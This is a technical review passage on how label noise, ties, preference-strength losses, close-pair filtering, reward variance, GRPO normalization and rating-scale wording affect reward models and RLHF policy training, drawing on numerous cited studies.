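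Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs in four public preference datasets, then training reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. These percentages slightly overstate how well the models held up, because guessing already gets 50%. A model that fell from 70% to 55% would keep 79% of its accuracy but lose three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

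The reason training tolerates random errors is that they pull every preference towards an even split without reversing it. If s is the share of swapped labels, then:

P(label favours A) = s + (1 − 2s) × P(A preferred to B)

With s = 0.3, a 95% preference becomes 68% and a 56% preference becomes 52%. Both stay above 50%, so the reward model can still learn which answer is better. But the score gaps shrink from 3 to 0.75 and from 0.25 to 0.10, and detecting a given preference takes about six times as many labels. Shen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in practice, with predicted probabilities clustering closer to 50% as they swapped more labels. So a reward model can have respectable accuracy but still estimate the size of the differences poorly.

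Their test is also easier than real data, because it spreads the errors evenly over easy and hard pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a more realistic simulation, in which raters make more mistakes when two outputs have similar scores. These errors rarely affect easy pairs. If most test pairs are also easy, failures on the close ones will barely lower overall accuracy.

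Errors that raters share are worse than random ones, because they can reverse a preference and collecting more labels does not average them out. A small workforce makes shared errors more likely. At one stage of the Anthropic project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data, so a habit shared by a few of them could have affected much of it.

### Anthropic's accuracy on better and better outputs

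The crowdworkers in that project held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues later judged poor compared with similar projects. Bai and colleagues also dropped the weakest preferences, so the pairs that workers found closest appear in neither the training data nor the tests.

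They collected helpfulness data in three stages, each with better outputs than the last, and trained a final reward model on all of it:

| Source of the outputs | Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several outputs (usually 16), as picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF, updated roughly every week | 22,000 | 67% |

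Accuracy fell as the outputs improved. Bai and colleagues give three reasons for lower accuracy on good outputs: harder judgments, fewer examples and smaller differences. All three could apply here, and the researchers could not separate their effects. The table shows that the second stage had more comparisons than the first but lower accuracy, so a shortage of examples does not easily explain the first drop, though it may have contributed to the second.

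Smaller differences could account for the whole decline. If every pair had the same gap, even a perfect reward model would match 74% of labels at a gap of 1.05 and 67% at a gap of 0.71. The researchers would have needed many votes on each pair of good outputs to find out whether the reward model was making mistakes by scoring the less popular output higher.

People find close pairs harder to judge. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite figures from OpenAI's earlier work on summaries. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a basic model's summary with a human one, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained policy. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some may have given in to their colleagues, but the increase suggests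 that many close pairs contained a difference people could recognise once someone pointed it out.

Bai and colleagues also looked for errors in the reward models at high scores. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, so some of the apparent improvement came from quirks of one half of the data. The test could easily have missed other errors, because the same workforce had labelled both halves.

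To fix this, they collected comparisons where the reward model needed them. They trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its outputs, added the results to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and policy. They used several versions of the policy at once to keep the outputs varied.

In a controlled test, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. If the later comparisons, between good outputs, had been mostly noise, replacing two thirds of the first-stage data with them should have made the policy worse.

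Their harmlessness data contained few examples of excellent replies to harmful requests, because crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. As a result, early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

More recent reward models also do worse on harder comparisons, though not always because the answers are close. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, using 2,985 items. NVIDIA's best model in the HelpSteer2-Preference study got 97.5% on ordinary chat items, which contrast a good response with a bad one. It got 85.7% on harder items, which Wang and colleagues describe as contrasting good with great. But many of the harder items use responses designed to mislead a judge, and some have labels from GPT-4.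 On an ordinary subset with human labels, the model scored 95.0%.

Accuracy on a fixed test set may not be the right target for a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that write a verdict instead of producing a number. In one test, a policy trained with a version that had 79.2% accuracy did better than a policy trained with a later, more accurate version. Another learned model judged the policies, so people might have ranked them differently.

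### Letting raters call a tie

A rater who sees no difference but has to choose will produce a label that looks like any other preference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, propose letting raters declare a tie and training on it, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model from 1967:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ × exp(r(B)))

The probability of preferring B has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. With θ = 2, raters call two equal outputs a tie one third of the time. When the scores differ by 1, they prefer the better output 58% of the time and declare a tie 27% of the time. The training penalty works as before, so a tie pulls the two scores together.

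If raters follow this model but the form has no tie option, and they guess evenly whenever they see no difference, the standard Bradley-Terry model learns gaps that are too small. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the size of the error. For close pairs, their formula simplifies to:

learned gap ≈ true gap × (1 − t²)

Here t is the share of raters who would call two equal outputs a tie. If t is one third, the gap in a close pair shrinks by 11%. If t is two thirds, it shrinks by 44%, while a gap of 3 shrinks by 28%. This makes small differences look even smaller beside large ones, whereas a uniform reduction would leave their relative sizes unchanged.

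The argument assumes that raters who are guessing pick each response equally often. The HelpSteer2 raters had to choose, and they often favored the same response in pairs with equal scores. A tie option might have hidden that agreement. Ties are most useful when raters see no difference between the responses, and a developer can check this by asking a sample of people to choose anyway and seeing whether their choices agree.

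How a developer handles ties also matters. Rankings of chatbots have counted a tie as half a win for each side, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes, and this shrinks gaps in the same way as even guesses. Dropping ties widens gaps under the 1967 model. With θ = 2, a gap of 1 becomes 1.31. Under Roger Davidson's 1970 model, dropping ties leaves gaps unchanged because the remaining votes still follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes this difference. Developers who discard ties are therefore making an assumption about their raters that they have probably not tested.

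In experiments, Liu, Ge and Zhu found that training with ties produced better policies than training without them. But language models supplied the tie labels, because the researchers could not find or afford enough human ones.

### Margins, weights and scores

Raters who mark an answer "slightly better" or "much better" give information that the standard loss ignores. In the table, g is the score of the preferred output minus the score of the other, m is the preference strength (1 for "slightly better" up to 3 for "much better"), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)):

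| Training method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | −log σ(g) |
| Margin | −log σ(g − m) |
| Scaled | −m × log σ(g) |
| Soft label | −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g) |

The margin loss pushes scores further apart for strong preferences. When two scores differ by 1, a margin of 3 raises the loss for a "much better" pair from 0.31 to 2.13. A margin of 1 raises the loss for a "slightly better" pair to 0.69, the standard loss for two equal scores, so training may exaggerate small differences. When Meta trained Llama 2, it avoided this for the closest pairs by giving them a margin of 0, and it used margins of 1, 2 and 3 for the three stronger levels of preference.

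The scaled loss instead counts a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The soft-label loss sets a target for the gap between the two scores, where the loss is lowest. If p is 0.65 for the weakest preferences, the target is 0.62, and training pulls the scores back together if the gap grows larger. If p is 0.95 for the strongest preferences, the target is 2.94.

All of these numbers are guesses by the developer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let training find them. They apply the threshold model of graded scores to the gap between two outputs, and learn the thresholds that separate "slightly better" from "better" and so on:

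P(strength level) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

This method did as well as the hand-set losses or better on several benchmarks. It also predicted preference strength to within one level about 85% of the time. But if the form has no tie option, a prediction that is off by one level can pick the wrong winner of a close pair, because "slightly better" for one answer is next to "slightly better" for the other. The method also assumes that all raters mean the same thing by "much better".

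Another option is regression on the graded scores, which minimises the squared error. The HelpSteer2 raters had both scored and compared the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could test the methods against each other with the same 70-billion-parameter starting model:

| Training method | RewardBench overall | Harder chat items |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
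| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression first, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well, and using one after the other did best. Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in scores and comparisons matters more than choosing between them, and that the two kinds of judgment complement each other. This seems right, although the margin of error on the overall figures is about one point, as large as several of the differences.

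Two other results suggest limits. Reward models trained to write out the raters' reasons before choosing did worse (88.1) than those trained only on which answer the raters had chosen (90.0). Policies trained directly on the comparisons with the standard, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on an automatic test with an error of about three points. Better use of preference strength had improved the reward model but made no visible difference to those policies.

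### Inferring strength from time and agreement

Most datasets contain no strength ratings, but some record how long raters took or how many of them agreed. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use these as signs of strength, on the theory that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Since some people are simply quicker than others, the method compares times only within a group, such as one rater's judgments. It ranks the group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. The probability that a comparison with gap g comes next is:

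exp(g) / (sum of exp(gap) over the comparisons left to rank + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. This comparison keeps the learned gaps positive, so the preferred output usually gets the higher score. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can mix in data without times.

In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard one to reach the same performance. The benefit disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the timing information. But the simulated raters erred on only about 8% of comparisons, far less often than people do on close pairs, and their response times followed a model in which stronger preferences led to faster choices. Real raters also take longer over long answers. Grouping comparisons by answer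 length as well as by rater might help, but each group would then be smaller.

### Allowing for unclear prompts

The same stated strength may also mean less on an unclear prompt than on a clear one. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust for this in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an output's score depends on how much likelier training has made it. Their main loss divides the margin loss's input by a number q, which a small network estimates for each prompt:

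loss = −log σ((g − m) / q)

When the reward model gives both outputs in a "slightly better" pair the same score, doubling q from 1 to 2 makes training push the scores apart less than half as strongly. Labels therefore affect training less on prompts where q is high.

The best version, which also corrected for response length, won 65.3% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. A version with the same q for every prompt won 56.6%, and the best version beat it in 57.7% of direct comparisons. A reward model judged all of these comparisons, so people's preferences could differ. The q values also may not measure human uncertainty, because 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data have only one pair of responses, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single pair cannot separate a small difference in quality from high noise.

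They also checked whether preference strength predicts what another rater will choose. For HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three judgments, they held out one judgment and kept the cases where the other raters agreed on a winner. When those raters' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, the held-out rater chose the same answer 96.35% of the time. Above 1.5, the held-out rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

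Perfect agreement among human raters is implausible, and the dataset's filter almost certainly explains it. The filter kept a pair only if its three closest judgments lay within two points of each other. Two raters who said "slightly better" (1) could therefore have a dissenter who slightly preferred the other answer (−1). If either of them had said "better" (2), a vote for the other answer would have been at least three points away, and the filter would have removed the pair. The audit's counts fit this explanation, since they match three votes per pair and 118 dissenting votes, all in the weakest group.

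The audit is therefore poor evidence that strong preferences are more reliable. The repeat test on people's own ChatGPT questions checks this better because no such filter guaranteed its result, but its sample was too small to be conclusive.

### Whether to discard close pairs

Many developers avoid these complications by deleting the pairs on which raters had weak preferences or disagreed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for this practice in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons and measured the strength of each preference by the average difference between the models' scores for the two responses. This value was negative when the models, on average, disagreed with the label. They divided the data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each.

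Reward models trained on the two weakest tenths of the data did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were right about 50% of the time. Reversing the labels in the weakest fifth made that data useful for training. Training on the strongest tenth alone did not produce the best model. The training loss quickly fell to almost zero, and the researchers think the model had learned superficial patterns.

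These results are partly circular, because the weakest pairs are the ones whose labels contradict what the reward models learned from the rest of the data. Training on them alone is bound to do badly on a test set that resembles the rest. Many of the labels are probably mistakes, since GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of them in the weakest group of test pairs. But some may come from people who wanted something different from the majority, and reversing those labels would record the opposite of what they preferred.

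*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation in which reward models trained on more ambiguous labels made worse choices than those trained on clearer ones. This also seems to support filtering out close pairs, but only indirectly, because filtering deletes ambiguous labels rather than replacing them with clearer ones.

Gooding and Mansoor tested keeping a mixture instead. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from OpenAI's summary comparisons: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, pairs with a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one.

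The sets also produced reward models with different strengths. The model trained on the spread followed experts' ratings of coherence (a correlation of 0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51) better than the one trained on the highest-agreement pairs. The model trained on the highest-agreement pairs did much better on factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35). A reward model may learn to recognise plain errors from easy pairs and learn about structure and emphasis from harder ones.

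This was one small study of summaries, and its random set was much like its spread set. Still, Gooding and Mansoor gave the highest-agreement set an advantage by filling it up to 2,000 with clear pairs, whereas a developer who deletes the close pairs ends up with less data. Their results do not show that pairs split 11 to 11 are worth keeping, and the lowest-agreement set performed poorly, which suggests that a reward model needs more than those.

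A developer with three votes per pair cannot tell which pairs people are evenly divided on. Three raters split 2–1 on 75% of pairs when opinion is truly even, but they also split on 63% of pairs where 70% of people prefer one response. Deleting every split pair therefore removes many pairs with a real difference in preference.

Keeping only unanimous votes also distorts the pairs that remain. Suppose people prefer one output 60–40 and three people vote on each pair. After filtering, 77% of the remaining labels will favour the more popular output, and the learned reward gap will be three times too large. Keeping every pair and using the majority's choice would give 65%. Training on all three votes separately gives the correct 60%, at no extra cost if the developer has already paid for them.

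## What a flat or noisy reward does to the policy

Labelling errors and forced guesses shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, and ratings that cluster near the top of the scale shrink them most among the best outputs. The reward model may still rank every pair correctly, but the policy also learns from the sizes of the gaps.

### Slow learning from close scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the rewards among the outputs the policy is likely to produce for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two such outputs. Accuracy depends only on which output in a pair scores higher, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance.

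They proved that the time training takes to raise average quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this minimum time rises tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. Training changes the policy in proportion to the advantages. When all the likely outputs score about the same, the advantages are near zero and each step hardly changes the policy. The proof also shows that low variance limits how fast the steps can grow, so later steps can't quickly make up for small early ones.

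Saturation can produce this problem. Suppose a reward model reproduces the mean scores from the worked five-point scale, which rise by 0.93 from quality 0 to quality 1 but by only 0.07 from quality 3 to quality 4. A policy whose outputs are split evenly between qualities 3 and 4 would then have a reward variance about 190 times lower than one split evenly between 0 and 1, and its minimum time would be nearly six times as long. A developer could restore the variance by multiplying every reward by 14, but that would also multiply any errors in the scores and the gaps between bad outputs.

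Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated the scores of an existing reward model as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing the ranking. The table shows some of these rewards, adjusted to a common scale:

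| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True quality | 0.256 | 100% |
| True quality, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, yet it raised true quality much more slowly than reward models that misranked a third of the pairs or more. For about the first two passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model did better than training on true quality itself. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

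Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass. But in the five learned models, variance rose together with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The compressed reward is the better test, but it shows only that accuracy isn't sufficient. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own scores but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

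Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that works well for one starting policy can be nearly flat for another. The same presumably holds as a single policy changes during training, so a reward model that separated its early outputs well may hardly separate its later ones.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows one way a policy can get stuck. Training reinforces an output in proportion to both its probability and its advantage, so a common mediocre output can gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. In their simulations, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy moved to the mediocre output and stalled. Once 99% of outputs are mediocre and 1% are the best, the reward variance is only 0.0004. When the researchers gave the mediocre output an incorrect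 reward of −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

A language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer showed a similar effect. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for satisfying either could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Giving a reward only when it satisfied both could teach it both. This suggests another problem with generous ratings, since a policy that gets nearly full marks for adequate work may stop improving.

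The policy keeps changing under a flat reward, because the KL penalty and any bonus for varied outputs still act on it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RAGEN-2*, using models they trained on tasks such as puzzles and mathematics. They sorted prompts by reward variance and found that as variance fell, the reward contributed less to the update, while the penalty and the bonus contributed as much as before. The models drifted towards stock reasoning that varied in wording but depended less and less on the prompt. In a separate test, training only on the highest-variance quarter of prompts worked best, and training on the lowest quarter worked worst. These rewards came from programs rather than people, but a KL penalty works the same way in RLHF.

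### Dividing by a small spread

GRPO, the best-known group-based algorithm, divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. This restores the update to full size when rewards are nearly flat, but it also scales up the errors in those rewards. For example, rewards of 0.801, 0.800, 0.799 and 0.800 give the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, namely +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random error. The share of reward variance that comes from quality falls as outputs become more alike, just as rater reliability does. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, quality accounts for 80% of the variance when its own standard deviation is 1, but only 4% when training has narrowed that to 0.1.

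Dividing by the standard deviation scales quality and error equally, so it doesn't change this share within a group. But it makes both prompts count equally, whereas the advantages on the 4% prompt would otherwise be less than half as large as those on the 80% prompt. Training therefore gives extra weight to the prompts on which the reward is least informative.

The extra weight matters most for systematic errors. Suppose a reward model scores long answers slightly too high. This bias hardly matters on a prompt where the answers differ clearly in quality. When the answers are equally good, length alone determines the update, and the division makes that update as large as any other.

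Li and colleagues tested the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chat prompts, using a learned reward model:

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved both quality and diversity, with GPT-4o judging the two win rates. The gain in diversity was small, since the model had scored 5.28 before training. In a version that also rewarded diversity, the count rose from 3.35 to 5.49, while the Arena-Hard result fell from 69.7% to 68.8%, well within the margin of error. Removing the division also changes the size of the updates, so some of the benefit may come from effectively using a different learning rate.

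On mathematics problems, where the reward was exactly 1 or 0, dividing by the group's standard deviation made little difference. A calculation in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) helps explain why. In a group of eight such rewards, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all eight are the same, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

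Rewards based on shares of human votes can vary much more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers recommendations scored by how many of 40 people named the item. If one recommendation in a group matches a single person's choice and the rest match nobody's, the division gives it the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. In one training run with this kind of reward, KL from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. The researchers call this a worst case. Another model trained stably once they controlled for length, and the division even helped in that case.

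Exact ties, such as four human ratings of 5, are safer than near-ties because they produce no update. But a reward model trained on such ratings might score the same outputs 4.92, 4.91, 4.93 and 4.92, and dividing by the spread of these scores would turn their small differences into a full-sized update.

The division can also distort what the policy learns without making it choose worse answers. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a model trained to forecast events and rewarded for accurate probabilities. Its probabilities became overconfident with the division, but the outcome it rated most likely was correct about as often as without it.

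Developers can't always drop the division safely. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to use software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, the share of outputs with the right format fell from 76% to zero, although average accuracy fell by only about one point.

Another option is to change which prompts contribute to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes GRPO as dividing by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO as omitting that division, and DAPO as changing which groups contribute. *RAGEN-2* went further and kept only the prompts with the highest reward variance. This raised average success on four tasks by 3.7 percentage points with GRPO but only 0.8 with Dr. GRPO.

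Such a filter works only if the variance reflects real differences in quality. In a navigation game, the filter's advantage disappeared when the researchers made the results of moves mostly random. With human ratings, such a filter could favour prompts that raters scored erratically.

### Win rates in place of scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the effects of amplified error in image generation. Reward models often gave nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and GRPO's division turned the tiny gaps into large advantages, which the paper calls "illusory advantages". With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

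When the standard deviation σ of a group's scores shrinks, the differences between the scores shrink with it, so the advantages keep the same typical size. The argument that the update grows in proportion to 1/σ therefore overstates the effect.

Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group and use the results as the reward:

win rate = number of other images beaten / (group size − 1)

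The table gives scores on the researchers' own test of how well images match their prompts, with an AI model as judge:

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 |
| Win rates from a model that compares images directly | 69.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching to relative comparisons is the main source of stability. The images support this conclusion, since converting the same scores to win rates removed much of the drift towards darkness. But the conversion accounts for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain over raw scores. The rest came with the comparison model, which may simply be more accurate.

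They also credit the wider spread of win rates, but that can't be the full explanation because their algorithm still divides by the standard deviation. Ranking can also exaggerate small differences: scores of 0.803, 0.802, 0.801 and 0.800 become win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A more likely benefit is that a win rate ignores how far ahead the winner is. In a group of eight, an image with an extreme raw score can have an advantage of 2.65, while the top image in a clear ranking has an advantage of 1.53. Once an image ranks first, exaggerating a feature that the reward model scores highly doesn't raise its win rate any further.

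The method tolerated random errors well. Reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the score from 69.5 to 67.9. But the method takes longer, because a group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. The time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

Win rates within a group always average one half, so the reward curve stays flat whether or not the policy improves. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO gives such a reward extra weight, about 14% in a group of eight. They also note that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better-scoring output gets +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are.

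### Errors among the best outputs

With enough training and a low enough learning rate, a developer can overcome slow progress and average out random error. Systematic errors among the best outputs still limit how good the policy can become. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the exact solution to the training objective, in which β is the weight of the KL penalty:

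trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an output with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0, by about 22,000. If the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly over that range, 63% of the trained policy's outputs have rewards above 0.9. With β = 0.02, 99% do.

Their theorem assumes that true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 among the starting policy's outputs. The reward may put those outputs in the wrong order, but its values must have the same uniform distribution. KL from the starting policy is then the same for every such reward, and the average true quality after training is:

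average quality = ∫₀¹ g(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

Here g(u) is the true quality of outputs that receive reward u. The exponential gives most of the weight to high rewards, so mistakes there matter most. With β = 0.1, a perfect reward gives an average quality of 0.90. A reward that ranks the worse half of outputs in reverse order lowers this average by only 0.002, but one that does the same to the better half lowers it to 0.60.

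Errors in ranking the best responses do more harm when the penalty is weaker. If the reward ranks the better half of responses in reverse order, average quality starts at 0.50, peaks at about 0.63 when β is near 0.2, then falls back towards 0.50 as β approaches zero, even though the reward keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward that ranks only the best 10% correctly soon comes close to the best possible result as the policy moves further from its starting point. They then tested rubrics as a way to tell excellent answers from good ones.

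The assumption about true quality is mild. If an output's quality means the share of the starting policy's outputs that it beats, quality is uniform by definition, and an average of 0.90 means beating 90% of them on average. The assumption about the reward is more restrictive because it rules out saturation. The theorem doesn't establish that real reward models make their worst errors at the top, but Bai and colleagues found that two reward models diverged late in training, which suggests that some do.

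### A reward that stops at 0.8

To see what saturation does, suppose true quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, but the reward equals quality only up to 0.8 and stays at 0.8 for anything better. The exponential formula gives these averages:

| Penalty weight β | Average quality, full reward | Average quality, capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

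The capped policy's average quality never passes 0.90. Training can move the policy away from outputs below 0.8, but outputs at 0.81 and 0.99 earn the same reward, so the best fifth of outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other, and their average quality is 0.90. Weakening the penalty only brings the policy closer to this limit.

The example falls outside the theorem because the cap gives a fifth of the outputs the same reward. The limit may also be less strict in practice. A policy that learns to explain things clearly in its weaker answers may improve its best ones too, and new ratings with stricter thresholds would separate the tied outputs.

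Real rating scales usually flatten gradually. Suppose the reward keeps rising above a quality of 0.8, but only a tenth as fast. With β = 0.02, average quality reaches 0.91, compared with 0.98 under the full reward. Reaching 0.98 requires a penalty ten times weaker, β = 0.002. The range from 0.8 to 1 is worth only 0.02 in reward, so a reward model that overvalues bullet points by 0.02 would score a bulleted answer of quality 0.8 the same as a plain one of quality 1. With β = 0.002, training would push the policy toward bullet points as strongly as toward higher quality.

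### Telling the problems apart

Successful training tends to cause these problems together. As the policy improves, its outputs gather where the reward is flattest, so the variance of their rewards falls. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the remaining errors in the reward start to drive the updates. Otherwise, progress slows, and the developer may be tempted to scale up the reward or weaken the penalty, which also gives errors more influence.

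A developer whose policy has stopped improving can look for different patterns. The table follows from the mechanisms, and no one has tested it as a diagnostic:

| Measurement | Slow learning | Amplified errors | Capped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rises slowly | Keeps rising | Levels off near its maximum |
| New human comparisons with earlier versions | Slow improvement | No improvement, or decline | Improvement, then a plateau |
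| KL from the starting model | Stays small | Keeps growing | Levels off, even with a weaker penalty |
| Effect of more training | Further improvement | More of the same odd features | Little change |

The first row doesn't work for win rates, because they always average one half. It also helps to record the standard deviation of the group's scores before the algorithm divides by it, because the division makes the advantages look ordinary even when the scores were almost identical.

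A small standard deviation may also mean that the outputs are equally good. Having people compare outputs from the same group can help test this. If they consistently prefer some outputs over others that the reward model scores almost equally, the reward misses a difference that people can see. An even split is less conclusive. A second reward model, trained on different raters' judgments, can also show whether small score gaps are reliable.

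The stock reasoning found in *RAGEN-2* needs a separate check because the outputs still look varied. *RAGEN-2* tested whether each piece of reasoning could be matched to the prompt that produced it, using the probabilities the model assigned. With 64 prompts, guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time. During training, matching accuracy fell before task performance did. The best version of the measure had a correlation of only 0.39 with final performance, but the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

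Checking a reward model's accuracy before training is a poor substitute for monitoring the training run. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and treated another reward model's scores as the true quality of the outputs. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring errors on outputs that scored below the policy's average usually raised the correlation, but not to 0.4.

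## Changing what raters are asked

A developer whose ratings cluster at the top of the scale can change the question before paying for more ratings. A new format improves discrimination only if real differences between outputs show up more strongly relative to the noise in the ratings. If raters use less of the scale, they will disagree by fewer points but separate outputs no better. The time each rating takes also matters, because raters could spend the same hours making more judgments in the old format.

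### Rewording the scale

The easiest change is to reword the options on the rating scale. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) analysed a 90-day experiment on the freelance marketplace where Filippas and colleagues had studied rising star ratings. After finishing a job, clients saw an extra private question, with the version chosen at random. One group rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Another answered the same question by choosing one of six descriptions, from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!". A third compared the freelancer with others they had hired, from the worst to the best. The verbal scales had three favourable options but only two unfavourable ones.

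On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were a 5, while the top category on the verbal scales never received more than 35.8%. In the threshold model's terms, the wording raised the top threshold without adding any categories.

The verbal answers also predicted rehiring. Freelancers whom a client called the best they had hired got more work from that client 1.56 times as often as average, compared with 1.18 times for those who received a 5. The numeric scores were still informative. When about 80% of people get the top mark, their rehiring rate can't exceed about 1.24 times the average. The observed 1.18 is close to that limit, so the scores had already identified most of the failures. But they couldn't separate exceptional freelancers from satisfactory ones, which a training reward has to do once every output is good.

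Telling clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score barely changed the average rating, which was 3.78 out of 5 with this assurance and 3.76 without it. Average ratings on the new questions didn't rise during the experiment, but Garg and Johari estimate that frequent users' ratings may inflate by a full point after 100 ratings. Few clients hire that often, but a paid rater of chatbot answers could reach 100 ratings within days. If a scale refers to the best work a rater has seen, the rater's standard also rises as the policy improves, so the same answer may earn a lower mark later.

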